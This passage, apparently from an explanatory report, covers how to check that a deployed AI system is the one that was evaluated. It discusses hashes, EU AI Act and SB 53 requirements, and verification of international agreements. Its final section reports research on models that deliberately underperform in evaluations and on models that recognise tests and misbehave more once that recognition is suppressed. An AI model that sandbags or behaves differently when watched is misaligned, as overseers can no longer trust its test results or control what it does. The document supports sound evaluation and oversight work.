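Publishing the software guards against a corrupt tool, and publishing every result guards against someone repeating a test until it passes. Imamura's audits of private code also face both problems. Schnabl and colleagues publish the system image, build scripts and hashes, but keep the questions secret so that companies cannot train on them. A regulator sees the questions in confidence.

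The invoice company should still publish its payment rule, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. A customer who reads the code can consider any case, and might notice a payment route that no test had tried. The company could keep the email classifier private and publish a signed test result for it.

### What the law requires after a change

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assess them against requirements in the Act before selling them. Under Article 43, a provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the assessment itself. In November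 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone these rules, which were due to apply from August 2026.

Annex V of the Act requires the provider's declaration of conformity to include the system's name and type, and any other unambiguous reference that allows people to identify and trace it. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an identity for the system. It does not require the reference to be a hash, and it gives users no right to proof that the system they reach is the one in the declaration.

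For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to keep up-to-date technical documents, including evaluation results, and to supply them to the authorities on request. Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, to conduct its own evaluation. Regulators could use this power to check a model's identity, but the Act does not require developers to have evidence of that identity ready.

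California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Each large developer explains in its safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. It does not require a hash, an attestation or any other proof that the deployed model is the one described in the report.

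Smaller changes could fall outside both laws. The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 changed the product's behaviour without changing the model, and a similar edit to a safety rule probably would not count as a substantial modification of the model under SB 53. Either law is unlikely to cover the invoice agent, because the EU's list of high-risk uses does not include paying bills and the company did not train the model.

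### Checking an agreement between governments

Governments might one day agree to deploy powerful models only after an evaluation finds the risks acceptable. Each would then have to check the others' deployed systems without learning their secrets and while expecting some of them to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of rule as an example and concludes that states could eventually verify compliance through six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, such as protected whistleblowers.

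Much of this technology did not exist when they wrote, or had not faced determined attackers. The double-blind pilot does not change that assessment much, because it worked among partners who were willing to rely on Google's computers and checks. A rival government would be unlikely to accept either. It would also have to look for undeclared data centres, which no attestation from a declared machine can reveal. This is partly why the approaches that rely on people matter.

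### When the model recognises the test

A matching hash proves that the tested and deployed models are identical, but the model may still behave differently in deployment if it can detect when it is being tested. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations as a problem for audits. Keeping the questions secret stops a model from learning them in advance, but the model may still detect that a question looks artificial.

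Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Later that year, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave some evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

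Evaluators can make their tests harder to recognise. The laboratory that tests the invoice agent could start from real emails that customers have agreed to share, and change only the account number or add one hidden instruction. It would also have to imitate the rest of the agent's surroundings, such as a mailbox with years of messages and a bank connection that responds normally. Testing the payment rule doesn't require these precautions, because the rule depends only on the account and the amount.
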